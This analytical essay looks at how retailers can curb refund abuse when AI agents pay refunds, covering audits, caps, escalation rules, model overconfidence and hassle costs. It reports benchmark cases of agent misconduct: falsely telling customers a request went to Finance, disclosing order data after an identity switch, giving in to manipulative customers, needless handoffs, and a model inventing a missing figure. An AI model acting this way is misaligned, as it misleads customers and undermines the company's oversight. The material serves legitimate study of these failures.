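Keeping the cap secret helps only for a while. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) analyzes people who change their behavior to get a favorable decision from software. Hiding a fixed rule from them can work better than randomizing while they act alone, but the advantage disappears once they pool a few observations. Fraud networks that trade methods on social media can easily share what they observe.

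Randomizing, by contrast, still helps when everyone knows about it. In the paper's experiments, a random mixture of two decision rules could outperform the best single rule when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard, and adding more rules helped little. A retailer could do something similar by applying a $100 cap to a random half of its requests and a $200 cap to the rest. The evidence comes from models of gaming rather than refund records, so it is uncertain how much a retailer would benefit.

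### Random audits

A random audit sends a request to a reviewer by chance, whatever its risk score. If the retailer audits claims below the cap, a false claim of any amount might be reviewed, but the audits have to be frequent to remove the incentive to stay under the cap. In the example, a false claim for $149 remains more attractive than one for $400 unless reviewers see at least 28% of such claims.

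Auditing 28% of all small refunds would cost far too much. The retailer can instead replace the cap with a chance of review that rises gradually with the amount. Suppose it starts at zero for $150 and reaches 100% at $500. In between, a chance of (1 − 150/*V*)/0.7 keeps the average payoff from a false claim at $150:

| Claim | Chance of review | Average payoff from a false claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
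| $200 | 36% | $150 |
| $300 | 71% | $150 |
| $400 | 89% | $150 |
| $500 | 100% | $150 |

Under this schedule, an abuser gains nothing by reducing a $400 claim to $149. Fewer honest customers face a reviewer than under a hard cap of $150, and publishing the schedule doesn't create a new way around it. The schedule does not stop someone from filing many small claims.

For small claims, a few random audits mainly provide information. Suppose the retailer adds 50 random audits a day from the 9,550 requests that its risk score did not flag. These requests include the other 110 abusive ones, so about 1.2% are abusive. After subtracting the money saved, the audits cost about $465 a day. Over 30 days, reviewers would see about 17 abusive claims and catch 12 of them. The retailer would learn slowly, but without the audits it would see only the abuse its score already detects, and a new trick could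 spread unnoticed.

Ordinary software should randomly select which transactions to audit, because a persuasive customer might talk the AI agent out of an audit. The software should record the result with the order rather than the chat, so that a customer who learns that a reviewer is coming can't avoid the review by closing the window and starting again.

Audits also need to cover every way of getting money. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models people who can cheat through several channels and finds that they stop only when the audit risk is high enough on every channel. If the retailer audits cash refunds but not store credits or replacement items, some abuse will probably move there. Something similar happened in Anthropic's office shop, where the agent went from being generous with discounts to being generous with refunds and credits.

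A firm can also use the results of its own inspections to learn where to audit. According to the same paper, it learns fastest when one level of audit risk deters everyone who uses a given channel, and more slowly when abusers fall into groups with different thresholds, because it has to find each threshold separately.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives the best audit policies against people who misreport, but leaves open what to do when audits give unreliable results, such as when refund reviewers miss 30% of false claims. A retailer is better off starting with a simple audit schedule and adjusting it than calculating an exact optimum.

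### Running totals per account

A limit on what one account can receive in a month makes it harder to split a large claim into small ones. If five $80 refunds form a single pattern of abuse, they put $400 at risk, so the retailer should apply the 3.5% threshold for $400 rather than the 16% threshold for $80. A repeat fraudster can open new accounts, so the retailer should also add up refunds across accounts that share a card, address or device. People in the same household share these too, so a link justifies a closer look but doesn't prove abuse.

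The retailer's choice of what to count matters as much as the limit. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) includes a fictional customer who has returned 15 of her 30 orders and now reports receiving the wrong product in a $152 order. Every return was an exchange for a different size, and she has brought the shop $5,880 in net revenue, so the correct decision is to approve her refund despite her suspicious-looking 50% return rate. *MemEvoBench* lists as a risk an agent that automatically declines refund-only requests from accounts with a return rate above 15%. The total amount refunded without goods coming back would be a better trigger for human review than the number of returns.

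Some patterns of abuse can't be seen in a single account. In a task from *Argo-Bench* (2026), delivery couriers share the refunds that their regular customers receive for falsely reporting orders as missing. An AI agent has to find these pairs in a year of company records and close their accounts. The records also contain a much larger number of innocent cases, such as a customer whose building has a package thief. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100, the same as the reference solution, so current agents can be useful for searching records after the transactions have taken place.

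The same task shows why a trigger for review should not also trigger punishment. Removing an honest courier costs the retailer about $384 in margin, while each fraudulent partnership costs about $140 in refunds. Before counting the cost of review, removal saves money only if the retailer is at least 73% sure the courier is guilty, but a much weaker suspicion can justify having a person look.

### Irreversible actions and changes of identity

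OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on whether the tool can change records, whether the company can reverse its actions, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A high rating can make the agent pause for a check. Chen and colleagues run their software check at the same point, just before the agent changes a record. A human check would fit there too.

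For the single-request rule, *V* should be the amount the retailer can't get back. A gift card code the customer can spend within minutes calls for more caution than a replacement that ships only after the customer returns the original item. But almost every payment is somewhat hard to reverse, so a rule that sends all irreversible actions to people would send them most refunds. The retailer can often make the action reversible instead, for example by holding a store credit for a day or waiting for the carrier to scan the returned parcel.

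Changes of identity or payment details are relatively rare, and an attacker who has taken over an account will probably need to make one. In one conversation from *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which tests agents with simulated customers, the customer switched identity midway. The agent accepted the switch, authenticated the new person and disclosed her order information. A cap on transaction amounts would not have prevented this harm, because it came from the disclosure.

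Honest customers replace cards, change their surnames and help elderly parents with orders, and a human reviewer in a chat window may be no better able than the agent to tell who is typing. A code sent to the phone number already on the account is cheaper than human review and probably more reliable. The retailer can reserve handoffs for people who fail that check or no longer have the phone.

A customer may also claim that somebody has already approved a refund. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support ticket with a planted comment in which the customer claims that a staff member agreed to a full refund and a discount. The agent can look for a staff-written record of that approval. If it finds none, a person should decide.

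### Policy gaps and repeated failure

When the refund policy does not cover a request, the agent may invent an answer. A reviewer can make a decision that the company will honor, and the company can add it to the policy so that the next such case needs no handoff. But agents often fail to notice that the policy does not cover a request.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can judge when to ask a human for help. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each of 300 coding and database tasks, and gave the models a tool for asking a human. The models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when they had complete information, but 4% to 24% when they had to judge when to ask.

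These success rates exaggerate the problem somewhat, because missing one gap was enough to fail a task. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex raised 14% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6 raised 61%, and only a little over half of each model's questions were relevant. Newer models may do better. Trinh and colleagues also found that Claude raised only 11% of the gaps when it had the task description but could not explore the database. Many gaps appear only during the work, so a retailer that checks only the customer's first message will miss them.

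The agent also needs somewhere to send the request. In another task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit, and the Finance approval it would need does not exist. A wrong reply promises the money or falsely claims that the agent has passed the request to Finance. In a related task, the company instructs the agent to tell customers that refused refunds are "with Finance." If the agent complies, the customer is left waiting for a decision that nobody will make. The retailer can guard against both failures by letting the agent announce a handoff only after the request has entered a reviewer's queue.

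Repeated failure is easier to define. According to Maginative's *How to Build AI Agents*, OpenAI's guide recommends human intervention when an agent keeps failing or when an action is high-risk. The simplest measure of repeated failure is how many times the customer has had to ask for the same thing, though even that is harder to count than it seems.

In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) tested models on 371 support dialogues. The policy required a handoff when the customer had raised the same unresolved request at least three times, in any wording, not counting messages that added new information. The models had to judge whether the agent had escalated exactly when it should. The small model GPT-5.4-nano was right 56% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78% and GPT-5.5 89%. When Mazza and Levi broke the policy into narrow questions and used ordinary code to do the counting, the small model reached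 82%. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that divides the work in a similar way. The language model can propose a handoff, but fixed rules determine whether it happens, using running counts from the conversation.

A count of three may still be too slow for an angry customer. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment at Alibaba, found that human agents were much less able to restore service quality once software had detected the customer's frustration. Fraudsters can also reach a reviewer by repeating themselves, so repetition should bring in a person without making approval more likely.

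### The agent's own confidence

Language models tend to be overconfident, so an agent can't simply hand off the cases it says it is unsure about. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked each model to review the finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
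| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A retailer could correct for a model that is always too optimistic by a similar amount. But the models were about as confident in their failures as in their successes, a more serious problem that no correction to the scale can fix. Given one successful task and one failed task, the model rated the successful one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If confidence barely distinguishes good claims from bad ones, the corrected estimate for nearly every refund will be close to the base rate, and almost no refunds will go to a person under the single-request rule.

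Other recent tests of stated confidence are mostly discouraging. Lin and colleagues followed four models through runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), stated confidence was either unrelated or inversely related to correctness in five of six frontier models. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence throughout, but concluded that the scores were useful for ranking cases. A retailer would have to test on its own claims whether they are useful for ranking refunds.

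*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces part of the problem to a few components inside the models. These components produce confident statements whether or not the answer is right. The paper suggests that training a model to be an assistant may make this worse.

When Kaddour and colleagues told the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad work alike and got no better at telling them apart. A retailer could ask a second agent to look for reasons to doubt a claim, but it would need to check that this doesn't just make the agent more suspicious of everyone.

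Refund abuse adds a difficulty that these tests do not include. An agent's confidence concerns its own work, such as whether it has found the right order and applied the policy correctly, so it can be high even when a claim is false, if the photograph is clear and the story consistent. Low confidence is therefore more useful for finding muddled requests than dishonest ones.

### How readily different models escalate

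Models differ in how much risk they accept before escalating, even when they have an accurate estimate of that risk. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions, including hotel cancellations, loan approvals and content moderation. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule had been in similar cases, and worked out the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

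For GPT-5-mini that point was 53%, so it usually acted even when it was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. For the smaller GPT-5-nano it was 91%. Two other models escalated so readily that their estimated thresholds came out above 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. A retailer's escalation rate could therefore rise or fall sharply when it upgrades its agent, even if its policy stays the same.

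The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, which means they should escalate whenever accuracy was below 75%. With this information and more time to reason, GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 87%, and Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 62% to 79%. Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation raised its share to 100%, even on a type of decision it had not seen in training.

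But when the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the trained model made one up and calculated correctly from it. At the four-to-one cost ratio, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The retailer should therefore estimate *p* from its own records and apply the rule in ordinary software, rather than leave the calculation to the agent.

Software built to decide when to hand a customer to a person can be accurate. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions and routes customers in a regulated industry. In testing, more than 90% of its handoffs were appropriate, and it made more than 90% of those that were needed. *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) describes a separate model that Intercom built for its customer-service agent, Fin. The model chooses between escalating, offering to escalate and letting Fin answer, and its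 choices matched the labels in Intercom's evaluation set 97.4% of the time.

Intercom uses this model for 90% of conversations and a larger language model for very long or complex ones. In a randomized comparison with its previous system, Fin resolved significantly more conversations, and the cost per resolution fell by about 3%. These results are encouraging for repair and appeals but offer little evidence about catching abuse, because the model is designed to identify customers who need a person, and a fraudster whose claim is going smoothly does not appear to need one.

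### When the customer asks for a person

Companies have little freedom to ignore a customer who asks for a person, especially once California's new requirement takes effect in January. Asking for a person is not suspicious in itself. In the Zurich coin-toss experiment, likely cheaters were slightly less inclined to choose a call with a person. A request made after the AI refuses a transaction is harder to interpret, because honest customers and fraudsters both have good reason to try someone else.

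The single-request rule doesn't apply to appeals, since it assumes that the agent would otherwise pay. Let *q* be the chance that the agent's refusal was wrong. A review then avoids most of the $60 cost of a false refusal, but it also gives an abuser a 30% chance of getting $80. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, and treating everyone whom the agent rightly refused as an abuser, the appeal pays for itself when

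0.95 × 60*q* > 5 + 0.3 × 80(1 − *q*),

or when *q* is above about 36%. A good agent should be wrong far less often than that, so on these numbers the retailer would reject most appeals without a review. But the $60 leaves out the honest customer's own loss and any legal duty to provide a person. Access to an appeal is better treated as a commitment to customers than as something each request has to earn.

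Agents can also give in too easily. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, describe a simulated airline customer who wanted compensation for a flight he had already taken. The agent told him that the policy ruled this out. When he asked whether it was calling him a liar and demanded a supervisor, the agent transferred him. Wu and colleagues count the transfer as a failure, although a company that promises access to a person might have to make it anyway.

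Their wider results suggest that agents often understand the policy but do not defend it. When simulated customers confidently suggested the wrong remedy, the agents recognized the problem in their private reasoning in 92% of conversations on average, but the three Gemini models failed to tell the customer in 23% to 34% of those cases. Instructing agents to expect insistence and explain the reasoning helped. In retail tests with persistent customers, it reduced Gemini 3.7 Flash's performance loss from 26% to 4%, though this measure covers all kinds of errors, not just unnecessary transfers.

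*CUEing User Simulators* describes a handoff that nobody requested. A customer asked to receive a price difference on a gift card instead of through PayPal. The agent correctly explained that it could no longer change the payment method, but then transferred the customer to a person, who could only have repeated the explanation.

Offering customers a handoff can increase demand for one. Fin's *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it* reports that most customers accept an offer of a person, even when the agent could have solved the problem. Fin gives no figure and has a commercial interest in its agent handling more conversations, but the claim is plausible because accepting takes very little effort at that moment. If the invented retailer's agent offered a person in 1,000 of its 10,000 daily conversations and 60% of customers accepted, it would add 600 handoffs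 to the 500 it already makes. At roughly $10 for each honest customer, the added handoffs would cost about $6,000 a day, and most of that money would buy no protection against abuse.

Intercom's Fin is designed to limit how often it offers customers a person. According to Intercom, Fin makes the offer when a customer is upset, repeats himself, asks how to contact support or types a word like "agent" without making clear what he wants. If the customer is upset, Fin may try to solve the problem first. It does not make the offer if it has already made one or if no human support is available. A clear request for a person can override a company's instruction not to escalate.

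Fin advises companies to describe the narrowest situation that requires a person. An instruction such as "escalate when the customer wants to discuss billing" covers many questions that the AI agent can answer. Fin's own support team once sent all pricing and billing questions to people while changes were frequent, because it did not trust the agent to be consistently accurate. The team wrote better reference material in the meantime and later gave those questions back to the agent.

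## Delay and hassle, and which users they drive away

Customers readily accept a human agent when an AI agent offers one, so a retailer may be tempted to make human agents tedious to reach instead. Long waits, extra forms and having to repeat the story cost the retailer little and might deter people with weak claims. A customer's hassle cost is the time, effort and annoyance of pursuing a request, and she abandons the request if she gives up before anyone decides it. Hassle is useful to the retailer only if abusers abandon their claims sooner than honest customers do.

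### The case for hassle

The classic argument for hassle comes from welfare economics. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) consider a government that wants to help people in need but can't observe who they are. It can require people to go through an ordeal, such as a tedious procedure, to qualify. Suppose a benefit is worth 100 units to one person and 10 to another, and going through the ordeal is as bad as losing 11 units for each of them. The second person stays away, because applying would leave him 1 unit worse off. The first still gains 89, and the government doesn't have to investigate either of them.

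Restrictions can even benefit the people they burden. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's numerical example, a low earner receives aid if her income stays below a limit, and a high earner could work less to pass as poor. If the limit is loose enough not to constrain the low earner, aid above 1.25 units leads the high earner to pretend. A stricter limit makes pretending less attractive to him, so aid can rise to 1.575. The low earner has to work less than she would like, but the larger payment more than makes up for it. Similarly, a retailer that kept out false claims with a small hassle might be able to offer a 60-day refund period instead of a 30-day one.

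An ordeal screens out impostors only if they value the benefit much less than the intended recipients do, or find the ordeal much more burdensome. Refunds rarely meet the first condition, since $80 is worth about as much to a liar as to an honest customer. An ordeal that sorts claims by value will discourage $10 claims more than $80 claims, whether or not they are true.

The burden of waiting also varies for reasons unrelated to honesty. Zeckhauser (2019), in *Strategic Sorting*, argues that waiting lines sort patients poorly when some find waiting much harder than others. A very sick single mother with three children may be unable to wait for care, while someone with a mild complaint may enjoy reading a magazine for an hour. In a chat queue, a fraudster can file another claim while he waits, but an honest customer on her lunch break may have to leave.

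Some kinds of hassle do burden liars more than honest customers. If the retailer asks for the broken headphones back, an honest customer spends twenty minutes packing something useless to her. A liar whose headphones work has to give them up, so he gains nothing from the lie. He could send an empty box, but that takes more effort and leaves evidence. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019) gives a similar example of a customer who has to bring a laptop to the shop to prove it is defective. Twenty minutes on hold would take as much of the honest customer's time but produce no evidence.

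### A first tier with little authority

Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, use a mathematical model to study hassle in complaints. Every complaint in the model starts with a first-tier agent who can pay only up to a limit. A customer who wants more has to go to a manager, which takes extra time and effort. She goes only if the extra money she expects is worth more to her than the extra hassle, and the company takes this into account when it sets the limit.

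Suppose the first tier can pay $20, and a customer would pay $15 to avoid the time and annoyance of reaching a manager. A customer who has lost $30 could get only $10 more from the manager, so she settles for $20. Someone who has lost $80 could get $60 more, so he escalates. The company saves $10 on the smaller complaint, along with the manager's time. In Dukes and Zhu's model, the tiers also screen out illegitimate claims, and a company can earn more by using them.

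*Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management*, an earlier version presented by Dukes (2016), looked for the structure that minimizes payouts while still honoring legitimate complaints. The first tier should have more authority when the product is more expensive. Tiers are profitable only if customers find escalation burdensome enough, so a company that made its managers easy to reach would lose the benefit.

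An AI agent with a refund cap is a first tier of this kind. Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Bad Customer Service Is Probably Here to Stay*, argue that chatbots, phone menus and hold times deter customers in the same way as a call-center worker who isn't allowed to pay. They also describe software that detects anger in callers' voices and transfers those who seem likely to leave the company. Passing frustrated customers to a person can be good service, but if the agent stalls everyone else, only the angriest customers get paid.

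Zeckhauser doesn't count a phone menu as an ordeal if it saves the organization more than callers would pay to talk to a person. By that test, an AI agent that quickly settles most refunds is efficient, but one that keeps a customer talking after reaching the limit of its authority imposes an ordeal, because the extra minutes save nobody any work.

Dukes and Zhu accuse some companies of profiting when honest people give up. *Why is customer service so bad?* describes an Indian call center that handled complaints for a seller of language-learning products. Its first-tier workers could replace items but were forbidden to offer refunds. They told customers who insisted on a refund to call the US headquarters during business hours, and the company kept the money of those who didn't call.

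Evidence of how common deliberate hassle is remains limited. Dukes and Zhu studied more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel and interviewed call-center managers. But Zhu told the Star Tribune (*"Your call is important to us"*, 2020) that they relied on anecdotes and published reports rather than measuring customer service across industries. Their model shows that deliberate hassle can be profitable, but not how many companies use it or how much they gain.

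A retailer could also profit this way without meaning to. Suppose the invented retailer adds a tiresome step to its refund process and 2% of its 9,800 honest customers give up. It keeps $15,680 a day that it owes them, almost as much as the $16,000 that all 200 abusers are trying to get. A manager who sees only that refunds have fallen could wrongly conclude that the step had reduced fraud.

Companies may later lose some of that money. According to a University of Minnesota summary of the research, companies that depend on long-term customers can be expected to use fewer tiers and probably charge higher prices to cover the cost. MSI's *Customer Frustration by Design?* warns that deliberate frustration can damage a company's reputation and eventually its profits. Dukes and Zhu expect tiers to be more common where competition is weak, as it is for many cable companies and airlines. A retailer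 has less to gain from frustrating customers who can buy the same headphones elsewhere.

### The abuser's sum

Hassle matters less to an abuser than his chances of being caught and punished. As before, *V* is the refund and *d* the reviewers' catch rate. Let *e* be the effort of inventing a claim and *q* now the chance that it goes to a reviewer, which makes the abuser wait at a cost of *c*. A refusal also brings a sanction worth *S* to him, such as the loss of his account. On average, he gains

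*V* − *e* − *q*(*d·V* + *c* + *d·S*).

If *V* = $80, *e* = $1, *d* = 0.7, *c* = $5 and *S* = $50, a handoff costs him an average of $56 in lost refunds, $5 in waiting and $35 in sanctions, or $96 in total. Filing stops paying when 96*q* exceeds 79, or when *q* is above about 82%. The table shows how this threshold moves when the retailer changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Chance of a handoff above which a false claim stops paying |
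| --- | --- |
| None | 82% |
| Waiting costs $10 instead of $5 | 78% |
| Reviewers catch 90% instead of 70% | 65% |
| Sanction is worth $100 instead of $50 | 60% |
| No sanction | None: it always pays |

Without a sanction, a false claim gains the abuser $18 on average, even if every claim goes to a person. He fails seven times in ten and loses $6 in effort and waiting each time, but he nets $74 when he succeeds. This average leaves out the embarrassment of lying to a person, which may stop an opportunist but probably not a practiced fraudster.

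Sanctions can also harm honest customers. In the earlier example, the risk score flagged 450 requests a day, 90 of them abusive. If reviewers refuse 70% of the abusive requests and wrongly refuse 5% of the honest ones, automatically sanctioning every customer who is refused would affect 63 abusers and 18 honest customers. Requiring the goods back before future refunds would be milder than closing accounts, and an honest customer could tolerate it.

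Delay can't replace a real check. Suppose the retailer makes everyone wait but nobody checks whether their stories are true. An honest customer still has a 5% chance of being refused because her photograph is blurred or her order number is missing. Her refund is worth 0.95 × $80 = $76 on average, so she quits when waiting costs more than that. An abuser who has tailored his story to the policy always gets the full $80. He spends $1 on the story, which leaves $79, so he quits only when waiting costs more than $79. Any wait long enough to drive him away would already have driven her away.

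If a reviewer at the end of the queue catches 70% of false claims, the abuser can expect only $24 from a claim. His effort costs him $1, so he quits when waiting costs more than $23, even without a sanction. The honest customer would still wait until the cost reached $76. In principle, the retailer could choose a wait that costs between these two amounts.

At $20 an hour, however, a waiting cost of $23 means 69 minutes in a queue. That is far too long for honest customers to wait, and well beyond the 15 minutes that California will soon allow before a callback. If the retailer adds the $50 sanction, the abuser loses money on any claim he knows will go to a reviewer, even with no wait.

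### When abuse takes many attempts

Delay burdens abusers more than honest customers when abuse takes many attempts. An honest customer usually asks for a refund once, but someone trying to talk the AI agent into an unauthorized discount may have to rephrase the request dozens of times. If each attempt involves a five-minute wait, a customer who asks once waits five minutes, while someone who tries sixty times waits five hours.

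If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, an abuser needs 1/*s* attempts on average. Ignoring the effort involved, an attempt is worthwhile only if the time spent waiting for it is worth less than the expected gain, *s·V*. The table assumes that *V*, the refund or discount, is $80 and values everyone's time at $20 an hour.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Average attempts per success | Total wait at five minutes each | Longest wait per attempt that still pays |
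| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% (honest customer) | About 1 | 5 minutes | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| 30% | 3.3 | 17 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 10% | 10 | 50 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 1 in 60 | 60 | 5 hours | 4 minutes |

A five-minute delay is therefore enough to make the one-in-sixty trick a waste of time. The retailer can spare most honest customers by starting the delay only after the agent has refused a request. Correcting a mistyped order number or sending a better photograph should not count as another attempt. The delay should apply only to asking the agent again, so a customer the agent wrongly refused can still go straight to a person.

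Opportunists mostly try once, so a delay on each attempt affects them no more than it affects honest customers. Some opportunists may drop an impulsive claim while they wait, but a customer with a genuine $15 complaint might give up just as quickly.

A repeat fraudster has to wait for each refund, but if every false claim succeeds, each five-minute wait costs him $1.67 and earns him $80. Delay starts to hurt him only after better checks have made most of his claims fail. Until then, a limit on total refunds will do more to contain the retailer's losses.

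Delay works best against people who manipulate an agent for fun, because they often need many attempts and waiting makes it less fun. In Anthropic's office shop, customers could keep pestering the agent over Slack with almost no effort, and a pause after each refused discount might have discouraged them. But at a drive-thru, the prankster who asked for 18,000 cups of water needed only one order, and a delay would have held up every car behind.

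The shop's discount codes also show a limit of this approach, since one customer could obtain a code and others could use it. If fifty people use a trick worth $80, it yields $4,000 in all, and a group of fraudsters would readily wait five hours for that. Delay gives the retailer some time to notice the attempts, but the retailer still has to fix the weakness.

Automation and multiple accounts both make delay less effective. Waiting barely inconveniences someone who uses software to make the attempts, and someone with sixty accounts can make sixty attempts during a single five-minute wait. The retailer can count attempts across linked accounts and tie them to something more expensive to multiply, such as a paid order. A five-minute gap then limits each order to twelve attempts an hour, even when waiting is no burden.

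### Who gives up

These calculations assume that people weigh the value of a refund against the trouble of waiting. Studies of welfare programs suggest that many people forget, get confused or never finish the process. In *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (Shepard and Wagner, 2025), the ordeal was a single extra step in signing up for free health insurance in Massachusetts.

People with incomes below the poverty line filled in a six-page application. If the state approved it, they received a letter asking them to choose a plan. Until 2010, the state enrolled them automatically if they didn't reply. It then suspended this policy to save money, so people had to choose a plan by phone, by mail or online, though all the plans remained free.

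New enrollment fell by 33% as soon as the state stopped enrolling people automatically, but it barely changed among people with slightly higher incomes, whom the policy had never covered. Enrollment jumped back up when the state briefly restored the policy. Earlier research suggests that raising premiums by about $470 a year would have reduced enrollment by a similar amount. Without automatic enrollment, people only had to answer a letter to get coverage. Shepard and Wagner estimate that a typical year of that coverage was worth $550 to $1,300 to the people who would have missed out.

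Few of these people seem to have been relying on the state to choose for them. If they had been, more would have chosen a plan once automatic enrollment ended, but the number of active choices stayed the same. Inattention and confusion most likely explain why they didn't reply. Immigrants and people whose addresses seemed unstable were less likely to reply.

People whom the state had enrolled automatically were younger than those who chose a plan themselves and a third less likely to have a chronic illness. They were also poorer, with incomes averaging 20% of the poverty line rather than 25%, and were 25% more likely to live in a highly disadvantaged area. The extra step screened out people who valued insurance less, as Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory predicts. But these people would have cost less to insure, so excluding them brought little or no gain. The same problem is even clearer with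 refunds. A customer who abandons a $15 claim values it less than someone with an $80 claim, but paying her would have cost only $15.

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment in 400 Indonesian villages. The experiment involved a program that paid very poor households about $130 a year for six years. In half the villages, officials visited households they thought might qualify and enrolled those that passed a test based on their possessions. In the other half, people had to travel a few kilometers to apply, wait in line and take the same test.

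Where people had to apply, the households that received aid were poorer, consuming 21% less per person than recipients in the other villages. The very poorest were also twice as likely to receive aid there, although only about 60% of them applied. Alatas and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to richer households, which expected to fail the test and so didn't make even the small effort of applying. These households resemble the abuser who would wait for a certain $80 but not for a 30% chance of it.

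Making the application harder didn't do more to separate poor applicants from rich ones. An earlier version, *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* (2013), reports that adding an average of 1.7 kilometers to the journey cut applications by about 17%, among rich and poor alike. Simulations suggested that waits would have to triple, to nine hours or more, to separate the two groups noticeably better. When the researchers tried long waits in a pilot, villagers gave one another times to come back.

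In the United States, extra hassle made the sorting of disability applicants worse. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, examined the closing of 118 Social Security offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10%, but the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. Each area had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer successful ones per quarter. If losing the office's help didn't cause other applicants to fail, about 79% of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with roughly half of all applications before the closings.

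The losses were largest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings. Longer journeys accounted for only 4% of the fall in applications. Congestion at the remaining offices accounted for 54%, although the average wait there rose by just 4.8 minutes and processing took 3.4 days longer. The other 42% came from further difficulties in switching offices.

The type of hassle probably explains much of the difference between Indonesia and the United States. Indonesian villagers mainly had to travel and wait, while disability applicants had to assemble medical records and complete long forms, often without the help they would have had before. Moynihan's *Is economics changing its mind about administrative burdens?* objects to ordeals because complicated procedures favor people with education, money, good health and flexible schedules. The people who most need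 help are often the least able to get through the process.

### From welfare offices to refunds

The percentages from these studies don't carry over to an online shop. A 33% fall in health insurance enrollment doesn't mean a third of customers would abandon a refund if they had to fill in another form. A customer who has just paid for broken headphones knows she is owed money, so she may be less likely to forget to claim it. But an $80 refund is worth far less than a year of health insurance, so it might take less hassle to make her give up.

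The programs were also meant to exclude different people from those a retailer wants to stop. Most of the richer Indonesian households had no plan to deceive anyone and stayed away because they expected to fail the test. A professional fraudster knows what the retailer checks and has prepared for it, so small hassles will probably deter him less than they deterred those households. They might still put off an opportunist who expects to be caught.

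Customers also have alternatives that welfare applicants lack. A customer who gives up on the refund process can shop elsewhere or ask her bank to reverse the payment. The retailer may then lose both the $80 and the customer. A retailer in a competitive market therefore has more reason than a government office to check who is giving up.

The risk that hassle falls hardest on disadvantaged people does seem to apply to commerce. Dukes and Zhu write that older people generally find online complaint processes harder and that Black and Latino customers are less inclined to complain than college-educated white customers. They infer that tiered service gives these groups smaller refunds, but they don't measure the refunds. The customers who persist don't necessarily have the best claims.

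Every extra contact also gives an honest customer another chance to give up. *Why is customer service so bad?* cites a 2010 study by Mike Desmarais in which a third of complaining customers had to call at least twice. A retailer that needs a photograph, a serial number and a return address should ask for all of them at once. If a customer leaves halfway through, a saved form and a reminder may bring her back. This might also bring back a few abusers, but the reviewer can check their claims.

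### Delaying the person, the payout or only flagged requests

A retailer can delay either the conversation with a reviewer or the payment. Zeckhauser makes a similar distinction between sitting in a doctor's waiting room and waiting at home for an appointment. A customer in a chat queue has to keep watching the screen. If the refund will arrive in three days, she can do other things while she waits, although the delay could still hurt if she needs the money for groceries.

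Making human staff hard to reach is a poor way to deter abuse, because a false claim that satisfies the AI agent gets paid without joining the queue. In the earlier example, 110 of the day's 200 abusive requests had low risk scores, so a longer wait for a person would not have affected them.

Delaying the payout affects every claim, but it helps only if the retailer learns something in the meantime. A carrier might find the parcel, the warehouse might open an empty box, or the same card might turn up in another claim. If nothing new emerges, the abuser still gets his $80 three days later, and the delay will hardly bother him because he can file other claims while he waits.

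Suppose that a three-day hold exposes 20% of false claims and costs the retailer $2 in goodwill for each honest customer. Holding all 10,000 refunds would stop 40 false claims worth $3,200 but cost $19,600 in goodwill. Holding only the 450 flagged refunds would stop 18 false claims worth $1,440 and cost $720, leaving a gain of $720. On these assumptions, holding an $80 refund is worthwhile when the chance of abuse exceeds about 11%, because

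0.2 × 80*p* > 2(1 − *p*).

A hold also gives a reviewer time to examine a flagged claim without making the customer wait in a queue, and the reviewer needs to contact her only if something is missing. The retailer loses some of the deterrent effect of a live conversation but takes up less of an honest customer's time. If the retailer flags her claim wrongly, a fixed decision date limits the harm, and the retailer can pay automatically if no reviewer has decided by then.

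Banks and card companies use holds in much the same way. *Using AI to write complaint letters?* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes a cruise passenger who bought a $25,000 ring on board, regretted it at home and disputed the charge as fraud. The card company put the charge on hold that night while it investigated. Couch-Friedman regards the case as buyer's remorse, not fraud, so the hold held up the jeweler's payment over an unfounded accusation. The case shows why a hold needs a prompt investigation, though one case can't show how much fraud such holds prevent.

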